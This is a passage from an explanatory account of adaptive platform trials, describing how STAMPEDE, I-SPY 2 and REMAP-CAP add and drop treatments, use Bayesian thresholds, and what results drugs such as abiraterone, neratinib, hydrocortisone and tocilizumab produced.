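Abiraterone's success also made a later comparison harder to interpret. In July 2014, the investigators began testing abiraterone combined with enzalutamide, another hormone-blocking drug. They compared the combination with standard care because nobody yet knew whether abiraterone alone would work in these patients. Once it was shown to work, doctors needed to know whether the combination was better than abiraterone alone, but STAMPEDE had not randomised anyone between the two. Attard, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Abiraterone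 acetate plus prednisolone with or without enzalutamide*, compared them indirectly, setting the combination's effect against that of abiraterone in the earlier patients. They found no sign of extra benefit, with a ratio between the two effects of 1.05 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.32). Severe side effects were more common with the combination (68% against 54%). They concluded that doctors should not combine the drugs, which seems right given the side effects, though the interval leaves room for a small gain in survival.

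STAMPEDE has tested ten research questions, according to *Metformin for patients with metastatic prostate cancer starting androgen deprivation therapy* (Gillessen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025). The most recent was about metformin, a cheap diabetes drug. It did not significantly improve survival, but it reduced the metabolic side effects of hormone therapy. Recruitment took more than six years, and standard care changed again during that time. Only 3% of the men received abiraterone or a similar drug, which most such patients would now be offered, so the trial provides little evidence about metformin alongside current treatment.

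STAMPEDE also shared one comparison with a separate trial called PATCH. Both tested skin patches containing oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, as a replacement for the usual hormone therapy. The two teams aligned their entry conditions and designs so that they could combine the data (Gilbert, Langley and colleagues, *Drug re-purposing to improve outcomes in the management of prostate cancer*, 2026). They aimed to show that patches were no more than 4 percentage points worse at keeping men alive and free of metastases for three years (*Transdermal Estradiol Patches in Locally Advanced Prostate Cancer*, 2026). The patches comfortably met this target. Among 1,360 men whose cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body, 87.1% of those on patches and 85.9% of those on the usual drugs were alive and free of metastases at three years (HealthDay, *Transdermal Estradiol Patches Noninferior to LHRH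 Agonists for Prostate Cancer*, 2026).

### How a new comparison gets in

STAMPEDE's managers treat each new comparison as a new trial that shares a protocol with the others. *This is a platform alteration* (Schiavone, Bathia and colleagues, 2019) lists 12 general criteria for adding a comparison, and four more for treatments aimed at patients with a particular biomarker. The treatment needs a sound scientific rationale and early evidence that it acts on the disease, and it should differ as much as possible from the trial's other treatments. Enough hospitals must be willing and able to take part. The proposal must have secure funding for central staff and pass independent peer review. Its results must still matter when they arrive, which usually rules out a question that another trial will answer first. For biomarker-based treatments, laboratories must be able to test for the biomarker reliably,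 and enough patients must have it.

The criteria leave room for judgement. Abiraterone with enzalutamide was not very different from abiraterone alone, but the investigators admitted it.

Another criterion is that recruitment to a new comparison must not jeopardise completion of the existing ones. Abiraterone met this test because recruitment was running ahead of plan. The investigators had expected to recruit 500 men a year, of whom about 143 would join the control arm. By 2011 they were recruiting about 700 a year, and with the celecoxib arms closed, 280 of those would have been controls without a new arm. Opening the abiraterone arm cut that to 200, so the original comparisons would gather data more slowly than without it, but still faster than originally planned.

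Abiraterone took 20 months to get from the first formal discussions to opening.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | The investigators apply to Janssen for support. |
| July 2010 | Cancer Research UK, the charity that is the trial's main funder, organises peer review. |
| Late 2010 to August 2011 | The investigators and Janssen settle the dose, drug supply, safety reporting and contracts. The steering committee reviews the revised protocol. |
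| Late August 2011 | The investigators submit the new arm to the regulator and ethics committee as a substantial amendment, a change that needs review before it takes effect. |
| September and October 2011 | Both bodies approve it without changes. Staff train the hospitals. |
| 12 October 2011 | Hospitals begin a 35-day period in which to obtain local approval. |
| 15 November 2011 | The arm opens, with 83 of 104 hospitals ready. |

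Later comparisons have followed much the same process. A specialist leads each one, often from outside the existing management group. For metformin, the team brought in a diabetes doctor. Before abiraterone, Cancer Research UK had no procedure for reviewing an extra arm in a trial it already funded, so it created a special form. It can now review some proposals between committee meetings if the investigators are not asking for money. Companies usually supply their own drugs. The charity extended its grant to cover metformin and a radiotherapy comparison, neither of which had an obvious commercial backer. Schiavone and colleagues advise costing each addition separately because opening dates slip.

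Drug supply can delay the opening of a new arm. For abiraterone with enzalutamide, the team had to run a public tender for distribution, which took more than 200 days. Staff also had to finish the new data forms before the arm opened, because the first safety analysis was due six weeks after the 100th patient joined and they expected to recruit quickly. The metformin arm was delayed while the investigators amended the protocol to reflect the new standard of care.

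Each hospital must accept the amendment, train its doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and put the new patient documents on its own headed paper. Because the arms share a control group and a single randomisation system, every hospital has to adopt the changes on the same day. On average, 70% have been ready by then, and the rest cannot recruit anyone to STAMPEDE until they are ready.

Because of this preparation, a platform does not necessarily open a new comparison any sooner. Love and colleagues asked the teams running STAMPEDE and two other British cancer trials how long it took from the first meeting about a new arm to the opening of the first hospital. They found a median of 30 months, which they say may be no quicker than starting a separate trial. Recruitment expands faster once a new comparison has opened. STAMPEDE originally took five years to have 80 hospitals recruiting, but each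 of the first four added comparisons reached that number within about four months. This contrast slightly overstates the advantage, because the investigators deliberately opened few hospitals in the original trial's first 18 months while they checked safety and whether patients would accept randomisation.

### One document or several

STAMPEDE has a single protocol, so everyone works from the same document. When the investigators add a comparison, they revise the sections on rationale, eligibility, treatment and statistics, and shorten the details of comparisons that have finished. A single protocol can still become long and unwieldy as treatments accumulate.

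The same trials unit also runs FOCUS4, a British umbrella trial in advanced colorectal cancer that opened in 2014 and groups patients by the genetics of their tumours. Like Lung-MAP, it is modular, with a master protocol and a separately versioned protocol for each comparison. Staff at a hospital that takes part in only some comparisons can therefore ignore the documents for the others.

FOCUS4's modular structure made it hard for both the regulator and the ethics committee to see it as one trial, and the committee did not accept the first application. The investigators responded by using "comparison" throughout and avoiding "trial" and "sub-trial". Even when the team changed only one comparison's protocol, it put the master protocol's version number on the amendment, and it had to keep reminding hospitals and reviewers of this. Amending different documents at different times also made it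 harder to keep them consistent.

FOCUS4's genetic groups each had their own control arm, so a hospital that was late preparing for one comparison could keep recruiting to the others. This avoided STAMPEDE's suspensions, but staff had to track by hand which hospitals were ready for which comparisons.

Love and colleagues recommend a single protocol when investigators expect to add few arms, and a modular one when the questions or diseases are quite separate or when some hospitals will not take part in every arm. STAMPEDE fits this advice only partly. By 2019 it had added more comparisons than FOCUS4, but they mostly involved the same patients, hospitals and control arm, so separate documents would have repeated much of the same material.

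## I-SPY 2: rules for when a breast cancer drug leaves the trial

STAMPEDE's investigators compared each treatment with the control at a few scheduled analyses. In I-SPY 2, an American platform trial in early breast cancer, statisticians updated the results every month and used them to change new patients' chances of getting each drug and to decide when a drug should leave. I-SPY 2 was a phase 2 trial, designed to find promising drugs for larger phase 3 trials to confirm. Its investigators tested 23 drugs or combinations between 2010 and 2022.

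### Patients, outcome and subtypes

*Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial's design. Women could join if they had stage II or III breast cancer, which has not spread to distant organs, and a tumour more than 2.5 cm across. The investigators excluded women with hormone-sensitive tumours at low risk of recurrence, who had less to gain from chemotherapy. Before surgery, everyone had chemotherapy with 12 weekly doses of paclitaxel, followed by four cycles of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide. Women in the research arms took a new drug alongside the paclitaxel.

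The main outcome was a pathological complete response, meaning pathologists found no invasive cancer in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. This takes about six months to measure. Patients who dropped out after starting treatment counted as not having responded.

Three tests divided the patients into eight subtypes. The first detected hormone receptors, through which oestrogen or progesterone can drive a tumour's growth, and the second detected high levels of HER2, a protein that passes on growth signals. The third, MammaPrint, measured the activity of 70 genes to separate high-risk from very high-risk tumours. The investigators used the subtypes to assign treatment, but they judged each drug in ten overlapping groups that they called signatures: all patients, hormone-positive, hormone-negative, HER2-positive, HER2-negative, very high MammaPrint risk, and the four combinations of hormone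 and HER2 status. A company might plausibly seek approval for a drug in any of these groups.

### How results changed the odds of assignment

I-SPY 2 used Bayesian statistics, in which analysts start with a probability for every possible value of an unknown quantity and revise those probabilities as data arrive. Suppose that before a drug's first patient, every response rate *p* from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If *s* of the first *n* patients respond, Bayes' rule weights each rate by how well it would have predicted that result:

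updated probability of *p* is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*)

The average of this updated distribution is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three responses in four patients, it is 67%, which is lower than the observed 75% because the starting assumption still has some influence.

Suppose four patients in one subtype have received each of three drugs, and that 30% of patients are known to respond to the control treatment. The probability that a drug beats the control is the share of its updated distribution above 30%. I-SPY 2 normally kept 20% of assignments for the control and divided the rest among the drugs in proportion to these probabilities, as Rugo, Olopade and colleagues (2016) explain in *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer*.

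| Drug | Responses | Updated estimate of response rate | Probability of beating the control | Share of new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 67% | 97% | 47% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 33% | 53% | 25% |
| C | 0 of 4 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Control | – | 30% | – | 20% |

In this method, called adaptive randomisation, chance still determines each assignment, but the odds depend on earlier results. Drug C still gets a small share of patients in case its poor results were due to chance. If its next patient responds, its probability of beating the control rises from 17% to 42%.

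The real calculation also treated the control rate as uncertain. A statistical model estimated the effects of hormone status, HER2 status and MammaPrint risk together, so results in one subtype influenced the estimates for others, much like the borrowing between baskets described earlier. Because surgery was months away, the statisticians used MRI scans to predict who would have a complete response, based on how much tumours had shrunk in earlier patients. They replaced these predictions with the actual results after surgery.

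### The exit rules

For each drug and signature, the statisticians calculated the probability that a hypothetical 300-patient phase 3 trial would succeed. Half the patients would receive the drug and half I-SPY 2's control treatment, and the outcome would be complete response.

| Outcome for the drug | Rule |
|---|---|
| Graduates | Predicted probability of success is at least 85% in one or more signatures |
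| Dropped for futility | Predicted probability of success is below 10% in all ten signatures |
| Stops without either | 120 patients have been assigned to the drug |

When an arm graduated, recruitment to it stopped immediately. The investigators announced the result only after all the arm's patients and their controls had undergone surgery, and they recalculated the probability with the complete data.

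To make the prediction, the statisticians worked out the 300-patient trial's power for every possible pair of true response rates, then averaged the answers according to how probable each pair was. A short formula gives nearly the same result:

predicted probability ≈ Φ[(*d* − 1.96*s*) / √(*s*² + *u*²)]

Here *d* is the estimated difference in response rates, *u* is the standard deviation of the current uncertainty about that difference, and *s* is the standard deviation of the chance error that the future trial would have. The difference observed in the future trial would have to be at least 1.96*s* to be statistically significant. Φ converts the number of standard deviations by which the expected result exceeds that threshold into a probability.

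### Neratinib, and veliparib with carboplatin

Neratinib blocks HER2 and related proteins. Between March 2010 and January 2013, 115 women who could be assessed received it and 78 joined the control group. In HER2-positive patients, neratinib replaced trastuzumab, the standard HER2 drug, so the trial compared two active treatments in that group.

| Signature | Response rate on neratinib | Response rate on control | Probability neratinib is better | Predicted probability of phase 3 success |
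|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive, hormone-negative | 56% | 33% | 95% | 79% |
| HER2-positive, hormone-positive | 30% | 17% | 91% | 65% |
| All HER2-positive | 39% | 23% | 95% | 73% |
| HER2-negative, hormone-positive | 14% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| All patients | 33% | 23% | 93% | 48% |

Neratinib graduated in the first of these signatures. The 95% probability interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for the response rate was 37% to 73% with neratinib and 11% to 54% with the control, which makes *u* about 14 percentage points. With *d* at 23 points and *s* at 5.6, the formula gives 78%, close to the published 79%. If the two response rates were known exactly, *u* would be zero and the probability would be 98%. Most of the doubt therefore came from I-SPY 2's limited data on the drug's effect rather than from the size of the future trial.

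The prediction had been at least 85% when recruitment stopped. The investigators had expected such falls and set the threshold high to allow for them. Some decline is likely whenever a drug leaves at a high point in its results, and monthly checks in ten signatures gave many chances for a temporary high. The statisticians used computer simulations to check how often the whole procedure would go wrong.

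The investigators did not publish the raw response counts for each subtype because they considered the model's estimates more precise. Without those counts, it is hard to judge how much the 33% control rate depends on the model. Only 22 controls were HER2-positive, and only some of those were hormone-negative. The graduation rule also did not take into account severe diarrhoea, which affected 38% of patients on neratinib and 4% of controls.

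The first regimen to graduate combined carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, with veliparib, which blocks an enzyme that repairs DNA. Rugo and colleagues compared 72 patients on the combination with 44 controls, all HER2-negative. In triple-negative cancer, which has neither hormone receptors nor high HER2, the estimated response rate was 51% on the combination and 26% on the control, and the predicted probability of phase 3 success was 88%. In hormone-positive patients the combination did no better than the control, with estimated response rates of 14% on the combination and 19% on the control.

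Later drugs were compared with far more controls, because the analysis could include women who had joined the trial before the drug was available. In 2026, Georgetown Lombardi Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Preoperative Dual Immunotherapy Combination Shows Promising Activity* reported that another arm, which combined the immunotherapies cemiplimab and fianlimab, had met the graduation threshold. The analysis compared 78 patients on the combination with 350 controls. Among HER2-negative patients, the estimated response rate was 44% with the combination and 21% in the control group.

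### What happened to the graduates

I-SPY 2 could not show how much veliparib had added to carboplatin. When Rugo presented the result in 2013, the official discussant, Lajos Pusztai, called veliparib's value in triple-negative disease uncertain, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Value of veliparib uncertain in triple-negative disease*. BrighTNess, a phase 3 trial with 634 triple-negative patients, separated the two drugs. The ASCO Post gives these response rates, with all three groups also receiving doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide:

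| Treatment in BrighTNess | Complete response |
|---|---|
| Paclitaxel | 31% |
| Paclitaxel and carboplatin | 58% |
| Paclitaxel, carboplatin and veliparib | 53% |

Veliparib added no benefit. ESMO Daily Reporter's *BrighTNess trial* reports that after a median follow-up of 4.5 years, carboplatin had also improved event-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or worsens, or the patient dies), but veliparib had not. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* suggests that a different dosing schedule might have worked better, but neither trial tested one.

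Yet I-SPY 2 had predicted the combination's effect well. It estimated that the combination would raise the response rate by 25 percentage points, and the difference in BrighTNess was 22 points. The graduation rule applied to the combination as a whole, and a company would have been wrong to read the result as evidence for its new drug.

Pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy that also graduated from I-SPY 2, did better. *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* cites the phase 3 trial KEYNOTE-522 as confirming its benefit in triple-negative cancer, where it became part of standard treatment. The evidence in hormone-positive, HER2-negative cancer is less clear. For these patients in I-SPY 2, *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy in Hormone Receptor-Positive Breast Cancer* reports an estimated response rate of 30% with pembrolizumab and 13% without it, but similar event-free survival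 after three years. Only 40 of them received the drug, too few to rule out a real difference in survival.

Nine of the 23 regimens graduated, and four of those have since won marketing approval in some form of early breast cancer, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025). Donald Berry designed I-SPY 2 and co-owns a company that designs adaptive trials. Approvals are an imperfect test of the graduation rule, because they may rest on a different use of the drug. Neratinib, for example, won approval after a trial in which patients took it or a placebo for a year after surgery and trastuzumab. By the time I-SPY 2's neratinib results appeared, doctors had begun giving HER2-positive patients pertuzumab as well as trastuzumab. The phase 3 trial that I-SPY 2 had modelled was therefore out of date, and the investigators had to redesign the planned trial to include both drugs.

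Graduation in a signature also does not mean the drug works in every subtype within it. Berry counted a graduation as a false positive only if no patients in the signature would benefit. Under that definition, a drug that helps only hormone-negative patients could graduate for all HER2-positive patients, and the graduation would not count as an error.

### The dispute over adaptive randomisation

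Berry wanted the trial to treat its own participants well, and considers this as important as treating future patients. The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, separates research, which aims at general knowledge, from medical practice, which aims to help the individual. Berry calls this separation outdated and objects to assigning patients to treatments that are doing poorly.

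Berry supports the argument with a simplified model in which nothing is known beforehand about two treatments. In a trial of 100 patients, the best adaptive strategy would produce about 65 successes on average. Fixed randomisation would produce 50, and always using the better treatment would produce 67. The model assumes that doctors learn each patient's result before the next patient arrives, which favours adaptation. I-SPY 2 had to wait months, until surgery, to learn each patient's result. It also did not use the best strategy, which would have been too complicated to compute and would have left out the randomisation that regulators and companies expected.

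Statisticians' main objection to shifting the odds of assignment during a trial is that groups of unequal size provide less information. Among HER2-positive patients, I-SPY 2 compared 65 on neratinib with 22 controls. Splitting the same 87 patients evenly would have cut the variance of the comparison by about a quarter. Part of the imbalance came from the control group's fixed 20% share, well below the third that the square-root rule gives for four drugs. Shifting the odds can also bias comparisons if the kind of patient who joins changes at the same time.

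Berry's reply uses neratinib as an example. Across all subtypes, 37% of patients on neratinib had a complete response, compared with 20% of controls. Berry estimates that if the investigators had assigned neratinib equally across subtypes, its rate would have been 27%, and so attributes 10 of the 17 percentage points between the two groups to adaptive randomisation.

This probably overstates the benefit to patients. The 10 points come from changing which women were in the neratinib arm, and filling an arm with women who respond well to any treatment raises its response rate without helping anyone. Berry argues that the true benefit was even larger, because most women steered away from neratinib received other new drugs, some of which worked better for them. That may be right, but showing it would require comparing the response rate of everyone in the trial with the rate expected under fixed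 odds.

Critics of the early outcome point out that a drug can clear visible cancer without extending life. Rugo and colleagues reply that complete response is closely tied to later outcomes in triple-negative cancer, where patients who achieve it are about 30 percentage points more likely to be alive and free of recurrence after three years. This is good evidence of a patient's prognosis but weaker evidence that a drug extends life, since tumours that disappear may have been easier to cure anyway.

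Even if every extra complete response brought the full benefit, raising the response rate by 25 percentage points would improve three-year event-free survival by only 7.5 points. If 70% of controls were event-free, a 300-patient trial would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting that gain. The phase 3 trial in the graduation rule was therefore probably too small to confirm an effect on survival, though it was large enough to confirm an effect on tumours.

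### I-SPY 2.2

In 2022 investigators replaced I-SPY 2 with a redesigned trial, I-SPY 2.2, to spare patients unnecessary chemotherapy. Khoury, Meisel and colleagues (2024) describe the new design in *Datopotamab–deruxtecan in early-stage breast cancer*. Treatment has up to three blocks: a new drug or combination without paclitaxel, then standard chemotherapy chosen for the patient's subtype, then doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide. After each of the first two blocks, patients whose MRI scan and biopsy suggest a complete response can go straight to surgery. Those whose tumours are barely shrinking after six weeks can move to the next block early.

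| | I-SPY 2 | I-SPY 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to new drugs | Adaptive | Equal odds |
| Subtypes based on | Hormone receptors, HER2 and MammaPrint | Hormone receptors, HER2 and gene signatures, including likely response to immunotherapy |
| Graduation | 85% predicted probability of success in a 300-patient trial | 85% probability that the response rate after the first block exceeds a fixed level (15% or 40%, depending on subtype), or that the full sequence beats the control |
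| Control for the full sequence | Patients in a control arm | Initially, a "dynamic control" estimated from 1,818 earlier I-SPY 2 patients |
| Maximum patients per drug | 120 | 100 |

The 85% threshold now applies to the probability that a treatment is better than the control, which is easier to reach than an 85% probability of success in a 300-patient trial. In neratinib's final results, the probability of superiority was at least 85% in six of the ten signatures, although the predicted probability of phase 3 success was below 85% in all of them. The dynamic control partly compensates for the easier threshold by giving most weight to whichever earlier treatment probably worked best in that subtype. Berry did not support the new trial.

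Khoury and colleagues tested datopotamab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy into tumour cells, in 103 patients. The drug did not graduate on its own in any subtype, but the full sequence graduated in one subtype of triple-negative cancer, with an estimated response rate of 41% compared with 16% for the dynamic control. Only 11 patients had that subtype, and four of them responded. Patients and doctors also departed from the plan. Only 20 of the 39 patients who had surgery after the first block had met the criteria for it, and the investigators have since introduced closer monitoring.

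Adding durvalumab, an immunotherapy, gave a better result. Shatsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) report in *Datopotamab-deruxtecan plus durvalumab in early-stage breast cancer* that the combination graduated after the first block in immune-positive cancer, the subtype most likely to respond to immunotherapy. Across all three blocks, the response rate in this subtype was 79%, about what standard treatment is expected to achieve. But 54% of the patients who responded did so after the new drugs alone, and 92% did so without doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide.

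In June 2026, *Rilvegostomig/T-DXd Shows Promise in Immune-Positive HER2- Early Breast Cancer* (Feldman, 2026) reported a similar pattern among 105 patients given another immunotherapy, rilvegostomig, with the antibody drug trastuzumab deruxtecan. After the first block, the estimated response rate was over 50% in immune-positive patients and below 10% in the others. This time the investigators also randomly assigned some patients to go straight to standard chemotherapy. Among immune-positive patients, final response rates were almost the same in the two groups, at 66% and 65% in hormone-positive cancer and 72% and 70% in hormone-negative cancer. The new drugs let many patients stop treatment early, although 14 patients developed lung inflammation, from which all recovered.

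## REMAP-CAP: a trial with a pandemic plan written in advance

REMAP-CAP is an international platform trial in severe community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection caught outside hospital that can put people in intensive care. Like I-SPY 2, it uses Bayesian updating and can assign more new patients to treatments that are doing well. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* traces the idea for the trial to the period after the 2009 influenza pandemic. The founders wanted to study ordinary pneumonia between pandemics and switch to a new infection when one arrived, so that they would not start too late in an epidemic.

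Many treatments for ordinary pneumonia still needed testing. REMAP-CAP's *Core Protocol* (2016) notes that high-quality randomised trials supported only 4 of 44 treatment recommendations in European guidelines and 11 of 43 in American ones. Development of the trial began in 2014, according to Berry. A British ethics committee approved it in April 2018, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Randomized, Embedded, Multifactorial, Adaptive Platform trial for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP)*. By January 2020, 52 intensive care units in 13 countries were taking part.

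### One patient in several domains

Doctors treating severe pneumonia make several decisions at once, such as which antibiotic to give and how to set the ventilator. For each decision it studies, REMAP-CAP has a set of competing treatments called a domain. Each patient gets exactly one option from the set, which can include "no treatment". In July 2019 the domains covered antibiotics, influenza drugs, corticosteroids (which reduce inflammation), ventilation, and how long to give a macrolide, a type of antibiotic.

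Angus, Berry and colleagues published that month's version of the core protocol as a supplement to *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) Study*. That version divides the plan into separate documents.

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Core protocol | Entry conditions, main outcome, randomisation, statistical principles and governance |
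| Domain appendices | The treatments in each domain, who can receive them, and any extra outcomes |
| Regional appendices | Local management, data handling and ethical requirements |
| Statistical appendix | The details of the analysis, which change as investigators add treatments |
| Pandemic appendix | Changes to the core during a pandemic |

Ethics committees review the core, the domain appendices and their own region's appendix, so an Australian committee need not review a change to Canadian arrangements. Hospitals also choose which domains to join. In STAMPEDE every hospital had to adopt a change on the same day, but in REMAP-CAP hospitals and countries may be using different versions, according to the trial's *Current Protocol Documents*.

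Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients with COVID-19 to one option from each of three treatment domains. The first domain offers hydrocortisone (a corticosteroid) for seven days, hydrocortisone only while blood pressure is dangerously low, or no hydrocortisone. The second offers tocilizumab, anakinra or no immune drug. The third offers plasma from recovered patients or no plasma. This gives 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2), so if 180 patients join with equal odds, only about ten receive each combination. But about 60 receive each hydrocortisone option, 60 each immune option, and 90 plasma. Three separate trials of that size would need 540 patients.

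The saving depends on each treatment having much the same effect whatever the patient receives in other domains. Investigators can specify possible interactions beforehand and estimate them, but the estimates are imprecise because few patients receive each combination.

Patients can join REMAP-CAP without qualifying for every domain. Someone already taking corticosteroids, for example, can still join domains other than the corticosteroid one. If a patient might qualify for a domain later, such as by needing a ventilator, the computer assigns the treatment for that domain at the start and reveals it only if they do. Nearly half of REMAP-CAP's patients have joined more than one domain.

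### What was ready before COVID-19

REMAP-CAP's 2016 core protocol already mentioned the possibility of a pandemic from an unknown virus. By July 2019 the protocol included a dormant category for patients with a pandemic infection, which the steering committee could activate. The trial's pandemic working group approved the first version of the *Pandemic Appendix to the Core Protocol* (2020) on 31 January 2020, before the trial had its first COVID-19 patient but more than a month after doctors learned of the disease. Even so, the appendix is written in general terms and treats a new influenza virus as the most likely cause of a pandemic.

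The appendix set out how the trial would change in a pandemic. Patients with suspected or proven pandemic infection would have their own statistical model, while other pneumonia patients would stay in the existing one. Hospitals could switch on the pandemic category within 24 hours, using their approvals for the core protocol if the appendix was still awaiting ethical approval. Any part of a hospital that could support failing organs would count as intensive care. The data monitoring committee could discuss interim results confidentially with public health authorities.

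The working group set defaults for other matters, but the steering committee could change the main outcome, the thresholds for stopping, and the entry conditions. The main outcome in ordinary times was death within 90 days. In a pandemic, the default was the number of days a patient was alive and out of intensive care during the first 21. The committee had to make its statistical choices before the first interim analysis of pandemic patients and publish them, so it could not choose rules to suit the results.

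The appendix proposed preparing "sleeping domains" that investigators could activate in a pandemic. It named no new drugs, and any new domain would still need ethical approval and contracts with hospitals.

### What investigators had to do in early 2020

The first patient with COVID-19 joined on 9 March 2020, 38 days after the working group had approved the appendix. Hospitals could start randomising patients to hydrocortisone that month because the trial already had a corticosteroid domain. New questions and new regions needed new documents, including REMAP-CAP's *U.S. Region-Specific Appendix* (2020), *COVID-19 Immunoglobulin Therapy Domain-Specific Appendix* (2020), which covered plasma, and *Vitamin C Domain-Specific Appendix* (2020).

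| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The working group approves the pandemic appendix. |
| 9 March | The first patient with COVID-19 joins. |
| 30 March | Investigators complete the first American regional appendix. |
| 19 April | Tocilizumab becomes available and the first patient joins the new immune modulation domain. Investigators complete the first plasma appendix. |
| 25 April | Investigators complete the first vitamin C appendix. |
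| 17 June | The steering committee stops the corticosteroid domain for COVID-19. |
| 20 June | Sarilumab becomes available. |

The immune modulation domain opened less than five months after doctors first identified the disease. STAMPEDE's investigators had needed 20 months to add abiraterone.

Hospitals also had to prepare. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes the work at the first American site, a health system in Pittsburgh. Staff had to win over its leadership, fit the trial into routine care, arrange for patients to consent remotely, and coordinate with other COVID-19 studies. *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials* reports that the number of sites has grown fivefold since March 2020, so many hospitals went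 through some version of this work.

### The statistical model and its thresholds

For COVID-19 patients in intensive care, the steering committee chose an outcome that the appendix had listed as an alternative to the default. The chosen outcome was the number of days, up to day 21, on which a patient was alive and needed neither breathing support nor drugs to maintain blood pressure. Patients who died in hospital scored −1. Survivors who needed support throughout scored 0, and higher scores meant faster recovery.

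At each point on this scale, the model compares the odds that patients on different treatments will score higher. It assumes that a treatment multiplies those odds by the same factor, called the odds ratio, at every point. An odds ratio above 1 means that patients do better. For example, if 64% of untreated patients survive, their odds of survival are 64 to 36, or 1.78. An odds ratio of 1.64 would raise those odds to 2.92, so about 74% would survive.

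The model adjusts for each patient's age, sex and hospital. It also adjusts for the two-week period in which they enrolled, because care and outcomes were changing quickly. It estimates the effects of these factors from patients in every domain, but it compares two treatments using patients who could have received either. The investigators started with neutral assumptions about the treatments and based their starting assumptions about age on British records of COVID-19 patients in intensive care.

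The thresholds for acting on the results changed between the core protocol, the pandemic defaults and the rules investigators finally used for immune drugs.

| Conclusion | Core protocol, July 2019 | Pandemic default, January 2020 | Immune modulation domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the treatment is the best in its domain | Probability of at least 99% | At least 95% | Above 99% |
| Inferiority: the treatment is not the best | Less than 1% probability of being the best | Less than 5% | Less than 0.25% |
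| Equivalence: two treatments have similar effects | At least 90% probability that neither raises the odds of death by more than 20% | The same margin, unless the outcome calls for another | Above 90% probability that the odds ratio is between 0.83 and 1.2 |
| Efficacy: the treatment is better than the control | – | – | Above 99% probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1 |
| Futility: a worthwhile benefit is unlikely | – | – | Less than 5% probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1.2 |

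The efficacy rule covers a case that the original rules miss. If two drugs are equally good and both much better than the control, each has only about a 50% probability of being the best, so neither can reach the 99% threshold. The stricter inferiority rule suits a domain with five options, because each treatment starts with a 20% chance of being the best, compared with 50% with two options. By using the futility rule, the investigators accept that they may drop a drug with a small benefit.

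When a result crosses a threshold, the data monitoring committee checks it before anyone acts on it. If one treatment proves superior, hospitals that have it give it to every eligible patient in that domain.

### Corticosteroids: stopping on outside evidence

On 16 June 2020, investigators in the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, another corticosteroid, reduced deaths from COVID-19. REMAP-CAP's steering committee stopped the corticosteroid domain for these patients the next day, without looking at any of the trial's own results. The committee no longer considered the drugs' effects uncertain enough to justify assigning patients to go without them.

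The investigators then analysed all 403 patients who had joined the domain except those who had withdrawn consent or had no recorded outcome. *Effect of Hydrocortisone on Mortality and Organ Support* (2020) gives the results.

| | Hydrocortisone for seven days | Hydrocortisone only during shock | No hydrocortisone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 137 | 141 | 101 |
| Deaths in hospital | 30% | 26% | 33% |
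| Median days free of organ support | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, among survivors | 11.5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Odds ratio against no hydrocortisone (95% probability interval) | 1.43 (0.91–2.27) | 1.22 (0.76–1.94) | – |
| Probability of being better than no hydrocortisone | 93% | 80% | – |

Neither hydrocortisone group reached the 99% threshold, and neither would have reached the 95% default from January. The apparent benefit came mostly from faster recovery. The probabilities that hydrocortisone improved survival were only 54% and 62%.

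The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5. They had recruited about four a day, and at that rate would have reached 1,000 in mid-November. In addition, 24 of the 113 hospitals in the domain offered only the two hydrocortisone options, so their patients could help show which schedule was better but not whether hydrocortisone worked.

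This was also the first interim analysis of severely ill COVID-19 patients, so after 100 days the trial had not yet used results to adjust patients' odds of assignment. Stopping was still the right decision. REMAP-CAP's thresholds applied only to its own data, and waiting to reach them would have meant withholding a type of drug that another trial had just found to save lives. Stopping meant that nobody learned whether giving hydrocortisone only during shock was as good as giving it for a week.

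### Tocilizumab and sarilumab

Tocilizumab and sarilumab are arthritis drugs that block the receptor for interleukin-6, a protein that helps drive inflammation. The immune modulation domain tested both, along with anakinra and interferon beta-1a, against a control of no immune drug. This time, every hospital had to include the control among its options.

An interim analysis of data up to 28 October 2020 gave tocilizumab a 99.75% probability of being better than the control, which met the efficacy threshold. The investigators stopped assigning patients to the control on 19 November but continued to compare the active drugs. Tocilizumab's estimated odds ratio fell from 1.87 to 1.64 as more patients were added, much as neratinib's results had weakened after it graduated from I-SPY 2. Sarilumab met the threshold at a later analysis. *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients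 with Covid-19* (Gordon, Mouncey and colleagues, 2021) reported the results for both drugs.

| | Tocilizumab | Sarilumab | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 353 | 48 | 402 |
| Median days free of organ support | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Odds ratio for this outcome (95% probability interval) | 1.64 (1.25–2.14) | 1.76 (1.17–2.91) | – |
| Probability of being better than the control | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | – |
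| Deaths in hospital | 98 of 350 (28%) | 10 of 45 (22%) | 142 of 397 (36%) |
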